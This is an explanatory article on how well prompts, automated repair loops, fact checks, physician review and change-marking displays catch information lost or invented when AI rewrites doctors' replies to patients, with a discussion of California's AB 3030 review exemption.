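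Even 2,000 characters is about five times the average length of doctors' replies in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so these figures aren't a target for portal messages. For patients, clarity may matter more than length. Guo and colleagues cite research linking simplified discharge instructions after prostate removal to fewer patient messages and emergency visits. The longer drafts in Small and colleagues' study were harder to read than the staff's replies, which could be a problem for patients who read poorly or are still learning English.

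Nothing in this evidence shows that a warm reply has to be less accurate. The doctor's message to the man who had prostate surgery could have become:

> I'm glad you're ready to get moving. You can walk now. Please don't cycle for six weeks, and don't take ibuprofen while you're on apixaban. Call us if you see clots in your urine or can't pass urine.

This version has 38 words, 11 more than the doctor's. It keeps all six facts and adds none, so its fact-recall and fact-precision are both 1.0. Most of its warmth comes from the first sentence, which contains no medical information, and the two reasons to call are almost exactly as the doctor wrote them.

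## Whether instructions and checking stop the errors

A clinic can try to prevent omissions and invented additions with instructions to the model, repair them automatically, or rely on a doctor to catch them before the message goes out. None of these safeguards stops every error, and several address only one of the two types.

| Safeguard | Addresses information loss | Addresses hallucinated additions |
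|---|---|---|
| Instruction that forbids new content | No | Yes |
| Instruction that says which facts to keep | Yes | No |
| Loop that puts missing items back | Yes | No |
| Two-way fact check before sending | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor reads only the edited reply | Barely | Partly |
| Doctor compares it with the source reply | Yes, if careful | Yes, if careful |

### Instructions to the model

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Luo and colleagues' stricter prompt, which forbids new facts and advice, slightly raised fact-precision in a small test. But forbidding new content doesn't prevent the model from leaving out information.

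To protect facts, the prompt has to specify what must stay. Asgari and colleagues eliminated major omissions from a set of clinical notes after telling the model which kinds of detail to record. A similar instruction for replies to patients might read, "Keep every number, date, drug, condition and reason to call."

An instruction makes an error less likely, but only checking the output shows whether the model obeyed. In Du and colleagues' study, for example, models often changed how certain a finding sounded even when told to keep hedges.

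### Putting missing items back

Another approach accepts that the model will lose information, then finds what is missing and restores it. Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*, tested this on 50 rheumatology texts from the British Medical Journal. The aim was plainer language, and the texts were not replies to patients. The loop has three steps:

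1. GPT-4 simplifies the text.
2. A program compares the result with the original and lists what is missing.
3. GPT-4 receives both texts and the list, and writes a new version that includes the missing items. The prompt also tells it to keep the language simple and add nothing that isn't in the original.

The researchers made the list in two ways. In one, software that recognizes biomedical terms listed every term in the original that was missing from the simplified text. In the other, a program listed words that occurred at least twice in the original but at most once in the simplified text, ignoring common words such as "the".

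They then measured how similar each new version was to the original in two ways. To compare meaning, they used a program that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers and calculates how closely the two lists match, with a maximum score of 1. To compare wording, they used a form of ROUGE, which counts shared words.

| What GPT-4 put back | Similarity in meaning | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.506 |
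| All missing terms | 0.916 | 0.656 |
| All missing words | 0.899 | 0.624 |
| The three missing terms GPT-4 ranked highest | 0.876 | 0.536 |
| Three missing terms chosen at random | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| A larger random set of missing terms | 0.897 | 0.605 |

Restoring every missing term worked best on both measures. Restoring the three terms GPT-4 chose as most important did slightly better than restoring a random choice on one measure and slightly worse on the other. This version of GPT-4 therefore couldn't reliably identify the losses that mattered.

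The main weakness is that Nandiraju and colleagues assumed a more similar text is more complete, without checking whether the lost facts had been restored. A text can contain the right terms but use them in false statements.

The comparison also leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. In the third step, GPT-4 saw the original again, which may have helped even without a list, but the researchers didn't test that. When they compared short summaries of the texts instead, restoring all the missing terms raised similarity in meaning only from 0.758 to 0.761, less than random terms did.

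Restoring terms can also undo the simplification. If GPT-4 replaced "hypertension" with "high blood pressure", the program could list "hypertension" as missing, and GPT-4 might then put it back. The researchers didn't measure whether the repaired texts were still easy to read.

The loop would do little to help the man who had prostate surgery. Apart from common words, only "urine" occurs twice in his doctor's reply, so it would be the only entry in the word list. The list of terms might include "clots", but probably not "six weeks", which isn't a medical term. The loop would also miss the lost instruction to call if he can't pass urine, because the word "urine" still appears in the false reassurance.

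A loop that listed missing facts instead of missing words would avoid most of these problems. For example, it could report to the model that the new version omits how long the cycling ban lasts. But each repair is another rewrite and can introduce new errors, so the tool would have to check the text again after each one.

### A fact check before sending

The two-way comparison that researchers use to score rewrites could also run before each message goes out. It can catch both lost information and hallucinated additions, and show the doctor which facts are in question.

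Checking also produces false alarms. When Luo and colleagues tested their checker on Llama's rewrites, it raised 453 flags on 163 messages, almost three per message. Human reviewers rejected 95 of these, so a doctor using this checker would see about six false alarms for every ten messages. A more faithful editor would trigger fewer flags, and the checker raised only 192 on Gemini's rewrites.

Many correct flags would also seem unimportant, since the two urologists who read the same rewrites found problems in only about one in five. If most warnings concern harmless phrases, doctors will probably start to dismiss them without reading, as happened at the clinics in Nairobi when their tool raised too many red alerts. It would help to show only the losses and additions that could change what the patient does, but the tool would then have to identify them.

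A tool could instead delete every flagged addition and restore every flagged loss without a doctor's review. This would save the doctor's time, but it would also delete harmless explanations such as "apixaban, a blood thinner". The doctor can usually decide whether to keep such explanations in a few seconds.

### How often doctors miss errors in drafts

Most hospitals rely on a clinician to read the message before it goes out. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written drafts, four of which contained a significant error:

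- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose illness the draft treated as a stomach virus

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least four others edited it but left the error in, so an edit isn't proof of a careful review.

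The drafts about the clot and the sick child left out the most important advice, to get urgent care. Only five physicians noticed the problem in the child's case. That draft offered sensible advice about stomach viruses, so physicians had to think of a different illness to see what was wrong.

Even so, 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A rewriting tool that seldom makes serious mistakes could have the same effect. However, the study was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies.

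Human review can work well for some errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

### What doctors change and what they leave

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question. One wrote an answer from scratch, one could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and one could tell GPT-4o how to change its draft.

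Doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly (23.6%), and 51 of the 144 they could change by instruction (35.4%). In the direct-editing group, the average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is roughly enough time to read the question and a 60-word answer once.

Most of the unchanged drafts were probably good. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 in the directly edited group and 5 in the group changed by instruction. They also rated both groups of AI-drafted answers as more accurate and complete. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, so some of this preference may reflect length.

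But some doctors left in advice they disagreed with. In one draft, the advice was that patients could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer suggests. A doctor could accept "hold off on cycling for a while" in place of "six weeks" for the same reason.

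Doctors seem to edit drafts more in live use. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in hospital pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. Those drafts had to fit real patients with long medical records, whereas the cataract questions were general. Clinicians in the pilots also ignored most drafts, so the two settings aren't directly comparable.

### How far drafts are from what doctors would write

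In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing models' drafts would need by comparing them with clinicians' replies to the same messages. Another model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. A sentence with no match counted as something the clinician would have to add, and unmatched text in the draft counted as something to delete.

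The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs. Its combined score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. The best small model they trained scored 0.25. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24, so clinicians also differ greatly in what they would tell the same patient.

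These figures are automated estimates, and no clinician edited a draft in the study. The combined score also gives additions and deletions equal weight, although deleting a sentence usually takes less effort than writing one. The scores may understate the quality of the drafts, because a clinician could accept good advice that differed from what they would have written.

Some of the missing content required clinical thinking. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of the drafts from small models without extra guidance. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking acid reflux medication. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

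Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, says that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy on it than on writing a reply from scratch. He guesses that drafts would have a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of the text.

### Checking a rewrite of one's own reply

These results apply only partly to rewriting because the reviewers were checking content a model had supplied. To catch the error about the sick child, a physician had to work out what the draft should have said. A doctor whose own reply has been rewritten already knows what it should say, and can compare the two texts without making the diagnosis again.

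The doctor also has much less to change when a model rewrites the doctor's answer than when it drafts one. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than 90% of the doctors' facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts in the Dartmouth study covered less than half of what clinicians had written, though that study used a different measure.

Knowing the original could also make the doctor less careful. A doctor who remembers writing "six weeks" may read "for a while" and mentally fill in the number. One who believes the tool changes only the tone may not check the content. After an afternoon of similar messages, the doctor may not remember whether they told a particular patient about clots.

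A reader who has both texts may still miss losses. Luo and colleagues gave a medical expert each patient's message, the doctor's reply and the rewrite. They report inaccuracies and speculation from this review, although the rewrites had also lost facts. The expert may have been looking mainly for false statements. In the NOHARM trial, physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had just shown them, so even content on the screen may not reach the final text.

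The doctor therefore has to look for losses deliberately, by checking that the content of each original sentence appears in the new version. Checking each new sentence against the original reveals the additions. This is the two-way check done by hand, and it takes little time for a short reply. The prostate patient's doctor would need to look for only six facts.

### Displays that mark changes

Software can make the comparison easier by marking what has changed. When doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study told GPT-4o to revise a draft, the screen showed new text in green and deleted text struck through in red. In five cases the model didn't do what the doctor had asked. For example, it deleted the second sentence when told to remove the third, and in another case it removed two extra sentences.

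The researchers say the marks, along with a button that restored earlier versions, helped doctors catch such mistakes quickly. But they didn't compare doctors who saw the marks with doctors who didn't, so we don't know how much the marks helped. The doctors were also watching for the result of an instruction they had just given.

Marks are less useful when a model rewrites the whole message. In the prostate patient's example, a display that compared the texts word by word would mark 18 of the doctor's 27 words as deleted and 49 of the rewrite's 58 words as new. The lost warning about clots would look no more important than the change from "You can walk" to "Walking is fine".

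Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested a different design in *Beyond the Chat*, with office workers editing sales emails. In their tool, InkSync, the model proposes separate edits, each tied to an exact passage, instead of replacing the whole text. The writer accepts or dismisses each edit, and any text the model doesn't propose to change stays exactly as it was.

InkSync also warns the writer when an edit adds new information and suggests web searches to verify it. The researchers found that people accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with this verification step. A separate screen for checking the finished text helped identify up to 73% of inaccurate edits.

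The team's earlier test of the editing tools showed the need for such checks. Of 200 emails people had edited, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. In a survey of 64 workers, 17% said that when a chatbot returned a new version of a document, they copied all of it.

These warnings cover only additions. The screen marks deleted words, but the writer gets no alert when an edit removes a fact. The searches also check whether a claim is true, but a doctor needs to know whether it was in the original reply. And how people check sales emails is weak evidence of how carefully a doctor would check a medical message.

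Still, proposing separate edits suits medical replies. The model could suggest a warm opening sentence and leave "Call us if you see clots in your urine or cannot pass urine" untouched. To delete that sentence, it would have to show the deletion as a proposed edit. For a complete rewrite, the tool could list changed facts instead of changed words, such as "No longer included: call about clots." Either display would direct the doctor's attention to the medical content, though doctors would need to test whether they catch more errors with it.

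### What the patient can't check

The patient can't make this comparison because he never sees the doctor's original reply. If the rewrite drops a warning about clots, the message can still seem complete and friendly to him.

A label saying that AI helped write the message might make him more cautious, but he still wouldn't know which sentences the doctor wrote or what the model removed. He could ask the clinic to confirm the whole message, but that would take up the time the tool was meant to save.

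The clinic could also attach the doctor's original reply. The patient could then see both reasons to call, even if the warmer version omitted them. However, he would also receive the curt or technical wording the doctor wanted to improve, and he might not know which version to follow where they differ. The clinic therefore still has to compare the two versions itself.

### California's rule for reviewed messages

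California law gives human review a lot of weight. When clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires the messages to include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a human at the clinic. In a letter or email, the notice must appear prominently at the beginning. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

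Neither requirement applies if the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law doesn't define this review. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to compare the message with an earlier text, check the patient's record or document any changes.

The law also doesn't mention rewriting. A model that edits a doctor's reply generates new text, so the edited reply probably counts as AI-generated, but a clinic might argue that the doctor is still the author. This makes little practical difference if the doctor reads the message before sending it, since the exemption would then apply. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients about AI either.

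A newer law, AB 1979, concerns professional judgment more directly. From January 1, 2027, it will require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that this duty covers systems whose predictions, recommendations or analysis aid clinical decisions. A tool meant only to reword replies would probably fall outside it, even if it sometimes adds advice by mistake.

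The exemption in California's AB 3030 makes sense if review reliably catches errors, but Biro and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. Every physician who sent a faulty draft in their simulation had the chance to read it first. Under AB 3030, a real patient could have received the same message with no notice about AI and no instructions for reaching a human.

A doctor reviewing the new version for the man who had prostate surgery would probably catch the visit in two weeks, since nobody had planned one. The reassurance about blood in the urine is harder to catch because it sounds like ordinary advice. If the doctor reads only the new version, nothing in it would remind them that the original told the patient to call about clots.
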